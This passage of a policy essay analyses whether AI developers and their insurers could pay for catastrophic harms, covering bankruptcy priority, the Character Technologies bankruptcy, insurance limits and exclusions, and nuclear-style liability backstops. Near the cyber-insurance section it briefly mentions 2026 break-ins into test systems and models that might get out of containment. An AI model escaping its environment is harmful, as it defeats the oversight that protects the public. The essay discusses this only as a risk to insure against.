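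While its sales hold up, Anthropic can pay these bills from revenue. On the lower figure, the bills average $45 billion to $64 billion a year, and its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or $67 billion at an annual rate. The danger to victims is that a disaster might drive customers away while the bills kept coming. If sales stopped, the payments alone would use up the $131.7 billion in two to three years, unless the suppliers agreed to renegotiate. A large tort claim could easily take longer than that to reach judgment.

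In bankruptcy, American law usually lets a company abandon contracts like these. The suppliers can then claim damages for what they lose, and their claims rank equally with those of tort victims. If everyone in that position receives the same fraction of what they are owed,

fraction of the loss paid = A / (L + C)

where C is the total that suppliers and other equally ranked creditors can claim. Suppose a $100 billion judgment, combined with a collapse in sales, bankrupts Anthropic while it still has $131.7 billion. If C is $450 billion, victims receive about 24% of their losses. Suppliers generally have to find other buyers for the capacity if they can, so C might be much smaller. At $225 billion, victims would receive about 41%. At $800 billion they would get 15%.

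Anthropic could pay the same $100 billion judgment in full if it stayed in business, so the outcome depends heavily on whether its customers and lenders stayed. In a bankruptcy, bondholders would also have a claim, and Anthropic's bonds are already rated one notch below investment grade. Google's and Amazon's shares in Anthropic would probably be worthless by then, but both companies could claim as suppliers alongside the victims.

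OpenAI has raised far more money since Trout wrote, but it has also promised to spend large sums. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, put its computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. If OpenAI went bankrupt and creditors could claim even a quarter of that, victims would be competing with $350 billion of other claims.

### Why a valuation is not money victims can collect

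A private company's valuation comes from the price that investors last paid for a share of it. They pay for profits they expect in the future, so the company does not hold the full amount in cash. If a company sells 5% of itself for $15 billion, it has a valuation of $300 billion but only $15 billion in new cash.

A developer's valuation does matter to victims, because a company can sell new shares to pay a judgment, though only if the business is still worth more than the judgment. Suppose a developer worth $300 billion has little cash and causes a disaster, and a court awards $20 billion. If the disaster cuts the value of the business to $60 billion, new investors could put in $20 billion for a third of the company, which would pay victims in full. If the value falls to $15 billion, no sensible investor would put in $20 billion, because even the whole company would be worth less than that.

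This developer needs to keep about 7% of its original value to survive a $20 billion judgment, and a third to survive a $100 billion judgment. It is likely to keep less value after a larger disaster, because customers may cancel, staff may leave, and a government may order the model offline. The developer's valuation before a disaster is therefore at best an upper limit on what victims could collect.

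The drop should be smaller for a company with other large businesses. People would probably still use Google's search engine after a disaster involving its AI models. If Alphabet went bankrupt, its creditors could take over the shares and sell them, or keep them and collect future profits. The assets available to pay damages would then include whatever the search and advertising businesses were still worth, which could be far more than Alphabet's net assets. The same accident would therefore cost Alphabet much more than it would cost a company that sells only AI.

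Some creditors also rank ahead of victims. A secured creditor has a right to particular property, such as the chips in a data centre, if the borrower doesn't repay. Suppose a developer has $10 billion in cash and chips that cost $30 billion, and owes $25 billion on loans secured by the chips. Its net assets are $15 billion on paper. After a disaster, the chips sell for only $15 billion, perhaps because other developers are selling theirs too. The lenders take all of that and are still owed $10 billion. Victims with a $20 billion judgment then share the $10 billion in cash with them, and receive $6.7 billion. Without the lenders' priority, they would have received $11.1 billion. The lawyers and bankers who run the bankruptcy are paid first in either case.

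Lenders can charge more interest when they see a risk, but strangers hurt by a company have no chance to negotiate beforehand. In 1996 the law professors Lucian Bebchuk and Jesse Fried argued that secured lenders should therefore not always be paid in full ahead of such people. If AI developers' lenders stood to lose money after a disaster, they would have a reason to ask about safety before lending. Congress has not adopted the idea, which would make borrowing more expensive for careful companies as well as careless ones.

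### The Character Technologies bankruptcy

Character Technologies, the company behind the Character.AI chatbots, shows how little money a developer can have left to pay damages. It filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to the court notice reproduced in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Lawsuits were part of the reason. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court application in which the company blamed its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Its chief executive also mentioned legal problems, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

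The company's high costs might well have caused it to fail even without the lawsuits. Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* reports from the court papers that the company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, mainly on computing power and specialist staff. It is therefore hard to say how much of the failure came from the families' suits, the states' suits and investigations, or an expensive product that made too little money.

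Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets*. At an auction in December 2026, a new company called Smirks and Pangs won the app and the business with a bid of $24.7 million in cash, and Disney won a licence to some of the technology for $20 million, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. The two cash bids total $44.7 million, less than 5% of the 2023 valuation. The company's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), puts the larger bid at over $32 million by including non-cash payment. A judge still had to approve the sales at a hearing due on 7 December.

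Character.AI had already lost some of its value before the lawsuits peaked. Google licensed its technology and rehired its founders in 2024. Disney has since appointed Character.AI's former chief executive and agreed to hire at least 60 of the company's employees, most of those who remained, for about $60 million a year in total, according to Legal Reader's *States Challenge Proposed Character.AI Data Sale*. Disney would spend three times as much on these salaries each year as on its one-time licence payment, and none of the salary money would go to creditors.

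The platform's private conversations were also hard to sell. They came from more than 21 million US accounts, about 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale, arguing that the company had promised users not to sell their information. CNA reports that Smirks and Pangs will not take the accounts or data of users under 18.

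The bankruptcy filing automatically paused private lawsuits against the company. States can usually continue their own enforcement cases, but they can't collect money outside the bankruptcy. The company is selling its assets "free and clear" of existing claims, so people already harmed could not pursue the new owner. They would have to seek compensation from the sale money, any insurance that covers their claims, and other defendants.

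The company estimated its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million. If two months of losses came out of the $44.7 million, about $27 million to $29 million would remain, enough to pay roughly a quarter to just over half of what it owes. This estimate is rough because secured debts and professional fees would reduce the amount available, cash the company already had would increase it, and suits that have not reached judgment may turn out to be worth much more than the company assumed. Creditors usually learn their share only after the sale, when the court approves a plan for dividing the money.

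The families who settled in January are in a better position if Google, which also agreed to settle, is paying much of the money. People who sue only Character Technologies have no second source of payment. The company's failure is poor evidence about disasters, but it shows that a company with millions of users can be unable to pay damages in ordinary lawsuits.

### Payable assets against five sizes of loss

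The table compares several developers' payable assets with losses of $1 billion, $20 billion, $100 billion, $1 trillion and $13 trillion. The last figure represents a million deaths at about $13 million each, the value of a statistical life that US government departments use to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. That value is based on what people will pay to reduce small risks of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $130 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $13 million to prevent one expected death.

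Courts don't use this figure to set damages. Awards for a death depend largely on lost income and the family's loss, and they vary widely between states. If they averaged only $1 million, a million deaths would still mean $1 trillion in damages.

Each entry shows A/L, the fraction of the loss that victims could collect, up to a maximum of 1.

| Developer and assumed payable assets | $1 billion | $20 billion | $100 billion | $1 trillion | $13 trillion |
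|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Character Technologies, $44.7 million before costs and other creditors | 0.04 | 0.002 | Below 0.001 | Below 0.001 | Below 0.001 |
| A small laboratory with $1 billion | 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.001 | Below 0.001 |
| Anthropic, $131.7 billion, all available to victims | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Anthropic, the same sum, but bankrupt at losses of $100 billion or more and sharing it with suppliers owed $450 billion | 1 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
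| Meta, $183 billion (net assets, end of 2024) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Alphabet, $325 billion (net assets, end of 2024) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| A company whose other businesses would still be worth $1.5 trillion | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.12 |

OpenAI and xAI are missing because there is no good figure for what victims could collect from either. Most of the other figures are probably higher than what victims could collect in a bankruptcy. Meta and Alphabet, for example, could not quickly sell their data centres for what they paid. But a solvent company can borrow against future profits, so Meta and Alphabet might be able to pay more than their net assets.

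If they stay in business, the large developers could pay most of the damages for losses up to $100 billion, but a much smaller share for larger losses. If Alphabet also had a 50% chance of escaping liability, it would pay about 16% of a $1 trillion loss on average.

Dean Ball, a policy writer who worked on AI in the Trump White House in 2025, argued in 2026 that liability for a loss of several trillion dollars adds no incentive to take care, because the loss exceeds what any developer is worth. He is right that the incentive stops growing once the loss exceeds the company's assets, but the company still has those assets to lose. If Anthropic were certain to be held liable and all its $131.7 billion were at stake, it would buy the $300 million precaution, which halves a 1% yearly risk. The precaution would save it $658 million a year in expected damages, whether the loss was $1 trillion or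 $10 trillion.

The developer would not spend $1 billion on the same reduction in risk, though, even if that saved society $5 billion or $50 billion a year. The gap between what it would spend and what it should spend therefore widens as the possible loss grows.

### Open-weight and foreign developers

A developer that sells access to a model usually earns more as more people use it, so its ability to pay tends to grow with the harm users could do. The developer of an open-weight model may earn nothing from most uses of it, so its assets may not grow as more people download the model and the risk rises. This matters most for small companies, since a company as large as Meta could pay a $20 billion judgment regardless of what it earned from its open-weight Llama models.

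Damages are harder to collect from a foreign developer. An American court can order a foreign company to pay, but if the company has no property in the United States, victims usually have to ask a court in its own country to enforce the order. French courts, for example, can refuse to enforce punitive damages that they consider disproportionate. The United States has no treaty with China on enforcing each other's civil judgments, and Chinese courts have enforced only a few American ones, in commercial disputes. So an American victim might be able to collect almost nothing from a Chinese developer, even a rich one. A developer that wants American customers or investors has more to lose, because courts can seize its property and income in the United States.

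### Racing by developers that could pay

Trout expected insolvency to be the main reason that frontier developers take too little care, as he had argued in earlier work. To his surprise, he concluded that other pressures matter at least as much, especially the race for market share. He asks readers to imagine that OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash at all times in case of a major accident. He doubts that Altman or Musk would act very differently.

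The thought experiment doesn't isolate the effect of racing. Managers who think they will never be held liable would also ignore the cash, because they wouldn't expect to lose it. Weak liability could explain Trout's other evidence just as well as racing could. He cites press reports of leading developers rushing their tests for dangerous abilities or finishing them after release, OpenAI's decision to disband the team working on controlling future superhuman systems, and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have higher priority.

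His account of how racing works is more persuasive. Competition encourages a developer to fix faults that annoy customers, such as invented facts. It does little for work on preventing rare disasters, because customers can't easily tell which developers have done that work, and the benefit may never show up while developers are competing for the market. A start-up that loses money also faces a more immediate threat to its survival from falling behind than from a lawsuit over something that has never happened.

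Suppose, for example, that the $300 million precaution also delays a release, and the developer loses $250 million a year in profit to a competitor. Society loses little, because customers buy from the competitor instead. But the precaution now costs the developer $550 million a year and, under strict liability, saves it at most $500 million in expected damages. Even a developer that is certain to be held liable and can pay for the whole disaster would skip it. Under Shavell's version of negligence, taking the precaution would free the developer from $1 billion a year in expected damages, so it would still be worth the cost.

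These are small sums for the leading developers. Anthropic took in about $183 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, and much of its spending on computing would continue if sales fell, so losing a day and a half of sales could cost it nearly as much as the $250 million in the example. Money also does not seem to have removed the pressure to race. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic says in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve "closing the loop", using AI to improve AI. He also reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will not slow development unless the rest of the industry does.

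Insolvency and racing can make each other worse. Under strict liability, a rival with only $20 billion in payable assets would save at most $100 million a year in damages by taking the $300 million precaution, so it would skip the precaution and release its model sooner. A richer developer that takes the precaution then loses customers to that rival. If every developer had enough at stake to take the precaution, all would face the delay, and each would lose fewer customers to the others.

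## What private insurers will cover

A developer's payable assets include whatever its insurers would pay, so insurance can compensate victims for damages the developer couldn't pay itself. Insurance can also change how the developer behaves, because an insurer that would have to pay for an accident has a reason to inspect the developer, charge it more for taking bigger risks, or refuse to cover it.

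But insurance can also reduce care, because a developer whose insurer will pay for its accidents has less reason to prevent them. Economists call this moral hazard. Whether insurance makes AI safer depends on whether it encourages care more than it reduces it, and on whether insurers will sell enough coverage to matter.

### When an insurer makes a developer more careful

According to Trout, insurers can fight moral hazard by making a customer pay part of each loss, basing its premium on its own risk, monitoring its conduct, requiring particular safety practices, and refusing to pay if it breaks the terms. When these efforts prevent more harm than the moral hazard causes, insurance has what Trout calls a "net regulatory effect". He argues that this is possible only where something was already making firms take too little care, because insurance could not improve on a threat of liability that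 worked perfectly.

The $300 million precaution, which halves a 1% yearly chance of a $100 billion loss, shows both effects. Suppose strict liability applies, the developer is certain to be held liable, and it has full cover at a fair price. Without the precaution, the premium is $1 billion a year. Taking the precaution lowers the premium to $500 million if the insurer can verify it, but otherwise leaves the premium unchanged.

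| Developer's payable assets | Yearly saving from the precaution, uninsured | Insured, but the insurer can't see the precaution | Insured, and the insurer can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $500 million (takes it) | $0 (skips it) | $500 million (takes it) |
| $20 billion | $100 million (skips it) | $0 (skips it) | $500 million (takes it) |

Insurance at best changes nothing for the richer developer and at worst removes its reason to take the precaution. It makes the poorer developer more careful, but only if the insurer can see what the developer is doing. The insurer's estimate of the reduction in risk doesn't need to be exact, because any discount above $300 million, or 60% of the true reduction, would be enough to make the precaution worthwhile.

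A deductible, the part of a loss that the customer pays first, reduces the discount an insurer must offer to get a developer to take the precaution. If a developer with $50 billion must pay the first $50 billion of any loss, the precaution reduces its own losses by $250 million a year, so the insurer has to offer a discount of only a little over $50 million.

Trout thinks insurance could make even rich developers more careful, because lack of money isn't the only reason developers take too little care. Managers who keep their jobs for a few years and report profits every quarter can easily ignore a 1% chance of disaster, but a premium would make the company pay for that risk this year. Developers also have too little reason to fund safety research that rivals could copy, while an insurer covering several developers would benefit from preventing accidents at any of them. American car insurers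 did something similar when they funded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, founded in 1959. Its crash tests have long influenced how manufacturers design cars, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

### Requiring developers to buy cover

A developer that couldn't pay for a disaster would not choose to insure against it, so a law would have to require insurance. Shavell's 2005 paper considered both this and a rule requiring firms to hold a minimum amount of assets. Trout finds that economic theory gives conflicting advice on which is better. Asset requirements might work better when a firm mainly controls how likely an accident is, and insurance when it mainly controls how much damage the accident does.

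The two rules would also let different companies operate. In the example, strict liability induced a developer to take the precaution only if it had at least $60 billion, and requiring developers to have that much would shut out nearly every small laboratory. Compulsory insurance would let in a small laboratory that could pay the premium, but the premium would be $500 million a year even after the laboratory had taken the precaution.

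Compulsory insurance fails to deter carelessness if insurers can't tell careful developers from careless ones, as Shavell found. In the table, it then makes the rich developer less careful and the poor one no more careful. It might still be worth having because it would provide money for victims, but lawmakers would need another way to make developers take care.

It also fails if courts seldom hold developers liable. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, objected when a draft report for California policymakers suggested that insurance alone could make companies bear the costs of the harm they cause. An insurer charges only for what its customer may have to pay. If the developer has a 50% chance of escaping liability, the precaution saves the insurer $250 million a year, and even an insurer with perfect information would not offer a discount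 large enough to cover the precaution's cost.

A developer could also satisfy a loosely written insurance requirement with a *captive*, an insurance company that it owns itself. CSIS says OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored this, and describes a captive as a partition of the company's own balance sheet. The money in a captive already belonged to the developer, so there is more to pay damages with only if the captive buys cover from outside insurers. Trout would therefore bar developers from relying on captives alone. He would limit compulsory insurance to catastrophes, because customers and ordinary liability already push developers to fix routine faults.

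### What developers can buy

AI companies have the usual business policies, including general liability insurance, which covers injuries and property damage, and cyber insurance. Few of these policies mention AI. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risks insurers cover fall under such "silent" policies, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, an October 2026 *Wall Street Journal* report published in the Hindustan Times. Courts tend to side with the customer when a policy is ambiguous, so Trout thinks insurers probably cover most small AI accidents now.

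Policies written specifically for AI have low limits. Munich Re, a large German insurer, covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, and CSIS says specialist policies pay any one customer at most $25 million to $50 million. OpenAI reportedly held more in October 2025, about $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, which relays the *Financial Times*. But it faced lawsuits that could run to billions, and it was considering setting aside investors' money to cover claims. In *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, Sellers (2026) reports from the company's prospectus that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

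Insurers have sold far more coverage to other industries. Trout puts the largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear plant operators, in the low billions of dollars. Some companies hold several policies, and he thinks none has more than $20 billion of coverage in total. The table shows how much of three losses each amount would cover.

| Cover | Limit | $1 billion loss | $20 billion loss | $100 billion loss |
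|---|---|---|---|---|
| Munich Re's AI policy | $50 million | 5% | 0.25% | 0.05% |
| OpenAI's reported cover, October 2025 | $300 million | 30% | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Largest programmes in any industry | $20 billion | 100% | 100% | 20% |

Even $20 billion of cover would add only about 15% to the $131.7 billion that Anthropic held in June. The same cover would let a laboratory with $1 billion pay a $20 billion judgment in full, but no insurer is known to offer such a laboratory anything close to that. Trout likewise expects insurance to do little to help the largest developers pay for the worst disasters, but much more to help smaller developers.

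Developers may want more cover than they can get. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the *Journal* that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that "it just doesn't exist on planet Earth". His company sells AI insurance, so he has a reason to describe demand as strong. Anthropic's prospectus warns that no single insurer, and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves if investors sue, so they have a reason to stress them. But the industry's limited funds support the warning. Trout puts the total surplus of American property and casualty insurers, roughly their assets minus what they owe, at about $1.1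 trillion. A $1 trillion AI disaster would use up nearly all of it, leaving little for hurricanes, fires and car crashes.

### The Verisk exclusions

Verisk, through its Insurance Services Office, writes standard policy wording that many American insurers use. In July 2025 it published optional forms that exclude generative AI from liability policies. The broadest, CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", which includes defamation. CG 40 48 excludes only personal and advertising injury, so a policyholder would still be covered if a chatbot's advice got somebody hurt. A third form, CG 35 08, excludes injuries and damage under the part of a policy covering products and finished work, according to Verisk's descriptions in Insurance Journal (2026).

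It is hard to count the insurers that have adopted the forms, because insurers usually file wording with state regulators before they use it. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 4,078 state-level records of generative AI exclusions by 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. The count comes from Trades Coverage, which sells insurance to contractors. It includes many filings by the same insurers, since a company that operates in 40 states may file in each. CSIS says more than 60 insurers filed AI exclusions in 2026.

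An insurer can add the exclusion once a form is in force, but its customers' policies may not contain it. AIG and Chubb can both use the Verisk forms. AIG says it adopts Verisk's standard forms automatically, but it has told regulators it has no current plans to use the AI exclusions. In July, Joe Lam, who helped write the forms at Verisk, didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. In November, Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, written by lawyers who advise policyholders, still described the rollout as limited.

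Another insurer, W.R. Berkley, has written a broader exclusion for policies that cover professional mistakes and claims against directors. It applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI. CSIS points out that an insurer could invoke this wording when a plaintiff merely claims that AI was involved.

These exclusions matter most to deployers. If a liable deployer's insurer won't pay, victims collect less from the deployer and have more reason to pursue the developer as well. The effect on developers' own policies is harder to judge, because large and unusual risks often go to specialist insurers that don't have to file their policy wording with the states. The Trades Coverage count leaves these insurers out.

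Marsh, the largest insurance broker, wants insurers to stop excluding AI from their policies. In October 2026 Nick Studer, who heads its brokerage business, wrote to leading insurers that such exclusions would be a "backward step" and would cause more disputes. Marsh said it would advise clients to look elsewhere if an insurer imposed them. The firm earns its money by arranging insurance, so it has an interest in policies that are worth buying. Studer also conceded that AI agents and autonomous decisions create new risks, which insurers, brokers and customers would have to work out together.

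### Why the limits are so low

Insurers can offer generous cover against ordinary risks because few of their customers will have an accident in the same year. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 businesses $10 million of cover each against mistakes by the AI models they use, and each business has a 1% chance of making a full claim in any year. The insurer expects to pay ten claims a year, or $100 million. If the claims are independent, there will almost never be more than 20 in a year, so about $200 million is enough to cover them.

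Now suppose that all 1,000 businesses use the same model, and the only danger is a defect that would hit them all at once. The average cost is still $100 million a year, but it now comes as one $10 billion bill every 100 years on average. The insurer must have $10 billion available at all times. If its investors want 8% a year for putting their money at risk, the premium for each business rises from about $107,000 to about $833,000. Few businesses would pay that, and few insurers could raise the $10 billion.

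According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not 1,000 or 10,000 claims caused by one developer's mistake. CSIS compares such a mistake to the security company CrowdStrike's faulty software update in 2024, which disabled computers at thousands of unrelated businesses. An insurer that covered both a developer and its customers might have to pay all of them for the same defect.

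Insurers can't spread the risk across many frontier developers, because there are so few. If five developers each paid a premium of $1 billion a year, the insurer would need 20 years without a claim to collect enough for one $100 billion disaster.

Insurers also have too little loss history to set a price. AI losses so far range from the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada owed after its chatbot gave a passenger wrong information to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. In a 2025 survey of 144 people in the Lloyd's of London insurance market, the organisers found that most answers rested on opinion rather than data. The same year, the Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, tested generative AI against nine standard criteria for insurability. CSIS reports that the technology failed three. Two were the largest possible loss and insurers' lack of information about their customers.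 CSIS describes the third as the frequency of losses in one place and their average size in another, but insurers have little data on either.

Unclear law makes risk even harder for insurers to estimate, because they have to judge the chance that courts will hold a customer liable as well as the chance of an accident. Courts have settled few of the questions about causation and fault. They have yet to establish how they will read the new exclusions, according to Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal.

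Ordinary policies do not cover some of the worst disasters. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure. If a group working for a foreign government used a model to shut down a power grid, the insurer might be able to refuse the claim under both the warlike-act and infrastructure exclusions. Policies also limit the payment for each underlying mistake. In Trout's example, a company with a limit of $5 million per claim faces 50 lawsuits over one data breach, and the insurer pays at most $5 million in total.

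Some of the new AI insurance policies cover only models that the customer has listed, and only when they are used for their declared purposes. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. Anthropic says in its prospectus that developers can't fully control what their models do. A black-box exclusion, read literally, might remove most of the cover that a frontier developer needs.

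### The lesson of cyber insurance

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security gathered experts to discuss how to expand the cyber insurance market. Officials hoped that insurers would learn from claims which defences worked and offer discounts to companies that adopted them, as fire insurers do for sprinklers. The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, argue that it did little to make computers more secure, and they expect AI insurance to do similarly little to make AI safer.

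They blame poor information first. Companies didn't report many attacks, and attackers changed their methods, so past claims were a poor guide to future ones. A surge in ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who raised premiums sharply. Insurers also struggled to judge each customer's security. Most relied on long questionnaires, but a company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, even if it had forgotten to turn it on for old accounts.

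Most insurers therefore set premiums mainly by a company's revenue and industry. That can keep an insurer solvent, because total premiums can match total claims even if each customer's premium is wrong. But a customer that improves its security doesn't get a lower premium, just as a developer gets no discount for a precaution its insurer can't see. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to have the same difficulty because AI systems are harder to assess than ordinary networks. They also expect insurers competing in a fast-growing market to avoid the expense of thorough inspections.

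Insurers may make harm harder to trace. Schwarcz and Wolff say cyber insurers may avoid collecting detailed reports on attacks, because plaintiffs could obtain them and strengthen their case against the customer. An insurer saves money when its customer has fewer accidents, and also when victims can prove less. Trout accepts that insurers have sometimes helped customers argue their way out of liability, but he thinks strict liability would give them less opportunity to do so.

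Others read the history of cyber insurance more favourably. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, insurers' nervousness in the 2010s helped make multi-factor authentication standard. CSIS goes further, saying that underwriters' demands determined what corporate security looked like in practice. But it also says the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security. Both readings could be right, since insurers can spread a simple measure that is easy to ask about without being able to judge a whole network. Frontier AI may have a few such measures. For example, an insurer could check whether a developer has cut its test systems off from the internet, which might have prevented some of the break-ins of 2026. Checking whether a model would behave well if it got out would be much harder.

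Sharkey and Abraham, in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, are also encouraged by cyber insurance, which began with tiny amounts of cover and is now a $16.5 billion business in the United States. They predict that AI insurance will grow in the same way and that worries about whether insurers can cover AI will prove exaggerated. Their prediction is about whether companies will be able to buy cover, so Schwarcz and Wolff could accept it and still doubt that the cover would make anyone safer.

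### Whether testing could make the risk insurable

AI insurers say they can inspect their customers more closely than cyber insurers did. According to the *Journal*, they often in effect audit a system before offering a policy, running simulated tests of how often it makes errors. Munich Re, for example, insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. Schwarcz and Wolff accept that this can work for narrow tools but note that such policies don't cover the dangers that worry people about advanced AI. An insurer can run a mortgage tool on thousands of old applications and count the mistakes, but it has no past cases to test for disasters that have never happened, and the developer may replace the model before the policy expires.

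Trout proposes concentrating the work in one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers), which would cover the few major developers for catastrophes only. It could afford expert inspectors, and no rival could undercut it by inspecting less. Trout's employer could gain from such a plan. A colleague of Trout's, in a reply to Schwarcz and Wolff published by the Institute for Law & AI, leaves open whether outside checks will turn into "box-ticking exercises".

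CSIS argues that the main obstacle to insuring AI is that insurers can't see which models their customers run, what they use them for, or whether their claimed safeguards exist. It argues that the other obstacles would be easier to remove once insurers had this information. It proposes a national database of AI incidents, modelled on the one for aviation, to give insurers the loss history they lack. It also proposes that governments license independent organisations to verify AI systems against auditable standards.

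*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) objects to proposals for licensed verifiers because developers would choose and pay them. Weil would require liability insurance instead, so that the insurer judging the risk would lose money if it got it wrong. This is an advantage over an auditor that only collects a fee. But cyber insurers also had their own money at stake, and most still found it cheaper to set prices by revenue and industry than to investigate each customer. Weil's plan therefore depends on there being few enough developers, and large enough sums at stake, to make inspecting each developer worth the cost.

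The CSIS paper focuses mainly on the risk that businesses without insurance will be slow to adopt AI, and its proposals best suit those businesses' everyday risks. Better information would help insurers price cover for a hospital's chatbot or a bank's screening tool. But one defect in a popular model could still affect thousands of customers on the same day, even if each had done well in its audit. For losses on that scale, CSIS wants Congress to prepare a federal layer of cover above what private insurers can pay.

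## Public and industry-wide backstops for losses beyond private insurance

A backstop is an arrangement, usually public or industry-wide, that pays for losses beyond what a company and its insurers can cover. Governments have created them for nuclear accidents and terrorism because private insurers would not cover the largest losses alone, and researchers have proposed several for AI. A good backstop would compensate the victims of a disaster that no developer could pay for, but it would not necessarily make developers more careful. Some designs would make the richest developers less careful.

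### The American nuclear system

Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, the owner of a commercial reactor assumes all liability for public damage from an accident. After a severe release of radiation, it must also waive most of its legal defences, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). Victims therefore know whom to sue and have little left to prove. This brings *a*, the chance of being held liable in the formula for the expected share paid, close to 1.

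Under the Price-Anderson Act, each nuclear plant site carries $500 million of private insurance, the most that insurers will sell. If the damage from an accident exceeds that, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme split the rest equally, up to $158 million a reactor plus a possible 5% surcharge. With the surcharge, about $16.3 billion is available for one accident. Owners pay into the industry pool only after an accident, and at most $24.7 million a reactor each year, so collecting the full amount would take more than six years. Congress would have to decide whether to pay for damage above the cap, and the Act doesn't specify where that money would come from.

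When a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979, private insurers had $140 million available, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. They advanced living expenses to families who left the area, reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action over economic losses. By the time the last lawsuit ended in 2003, they had paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. No American accident has ever drawn on the industry pool, so it is untested.

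A much worse accident could exceed the cap. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 did more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, and the Japanese government had to step in. Liability for a similar American accident, involving three reactors at one site, would be capped at $47.8 billion. Critics therefore call the cap an unjustified subsidy to nuclear power. Supporters reply that it gives victims a secure source of money at little cost to taxpayers.

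Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, point out that the government has made a modest profit from the system. That doesn't prove there is no subsidy, because an insurer that charges too little for a rare disaster also makes money every year until the disaster happens.

The industry pool gives an individual owner little financial reason to be careful. If an accident used up the whole $16.3 billion, a company that owned only the damaged reactor would pay about $166 million, or 1% of the total. A company that owned one undamaged reactor elsewhere would pay the same. Reactor owners have other reasons to take care, since an accident can destroy an expensive plant and a federal agency can withhold or revoke their licences. AI developers have no comparable regulator in the United States.

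Nuclear reactors below 100 megawatts are exempt from the industry-wide pool. Their owners carry at most $74 million of insurance, and the government pays for damage above that, up to a total of $560 million. A similar exemption for AI would cover the small laboratories least able to pay for a disaster.

### Strict, exclusive and capped liability for AI

Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposes a similar system for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. A law might define them by the size of the loss, the kind of technical failure, or the involvement of biological weapons or critical infrastructure. The developer would be strictly liable, and victims could sue nobody else. The law would cap the developer's total liability and require it to carry insurance. Victims would still have to trace the harm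 to a particular developer, which isn't necessary with a reactor.

Trout argues that premiums would be prohibitive without a cap on liability. He points out that a developer's assets already limit what it can pay, so a cap need not weaken deterrence if lawmakers set it well above what developers could afford and make them buy insurance. He thinks raising the cap far beyond about $200 billion would probably reduce AI development without making developers more careful.

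Commercial insurers could probably cover only about $20 billion for one company. If Congress set the liability cap there so that developers could insure the whole amount, the expected share of damages paid in a $100 billion disaster could not exceed 0.2, however rich the developer and however certain the verdict. Even the richest developer would then behave like one with only $20 billion and skip the $300 million precaution, because it would save at most $100 million a year in damages. An insurer with perfect information would cut the premium by only the same $100 million.

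The cap would have to reach $60 billion, the same threshold that applies to a developer's assets under strict liability. Trout's two conditions, that the cap exceed what developers could afford and that insurance match it, therefore conflict for the richest companies.

Developers would give up some chance of escaping liability in exchange for the cap. The table shows the effect on the expected share of a $100 billion loss, assuming each developer has a 50% chance of escaping liability now and no chance under the new law.

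| Payable assets before insurance | Share now | Share with certain liability, a $20 billion cap and full insurance |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.005 | 0.2 |
| $50 billion | 0.25 | 0.2 |
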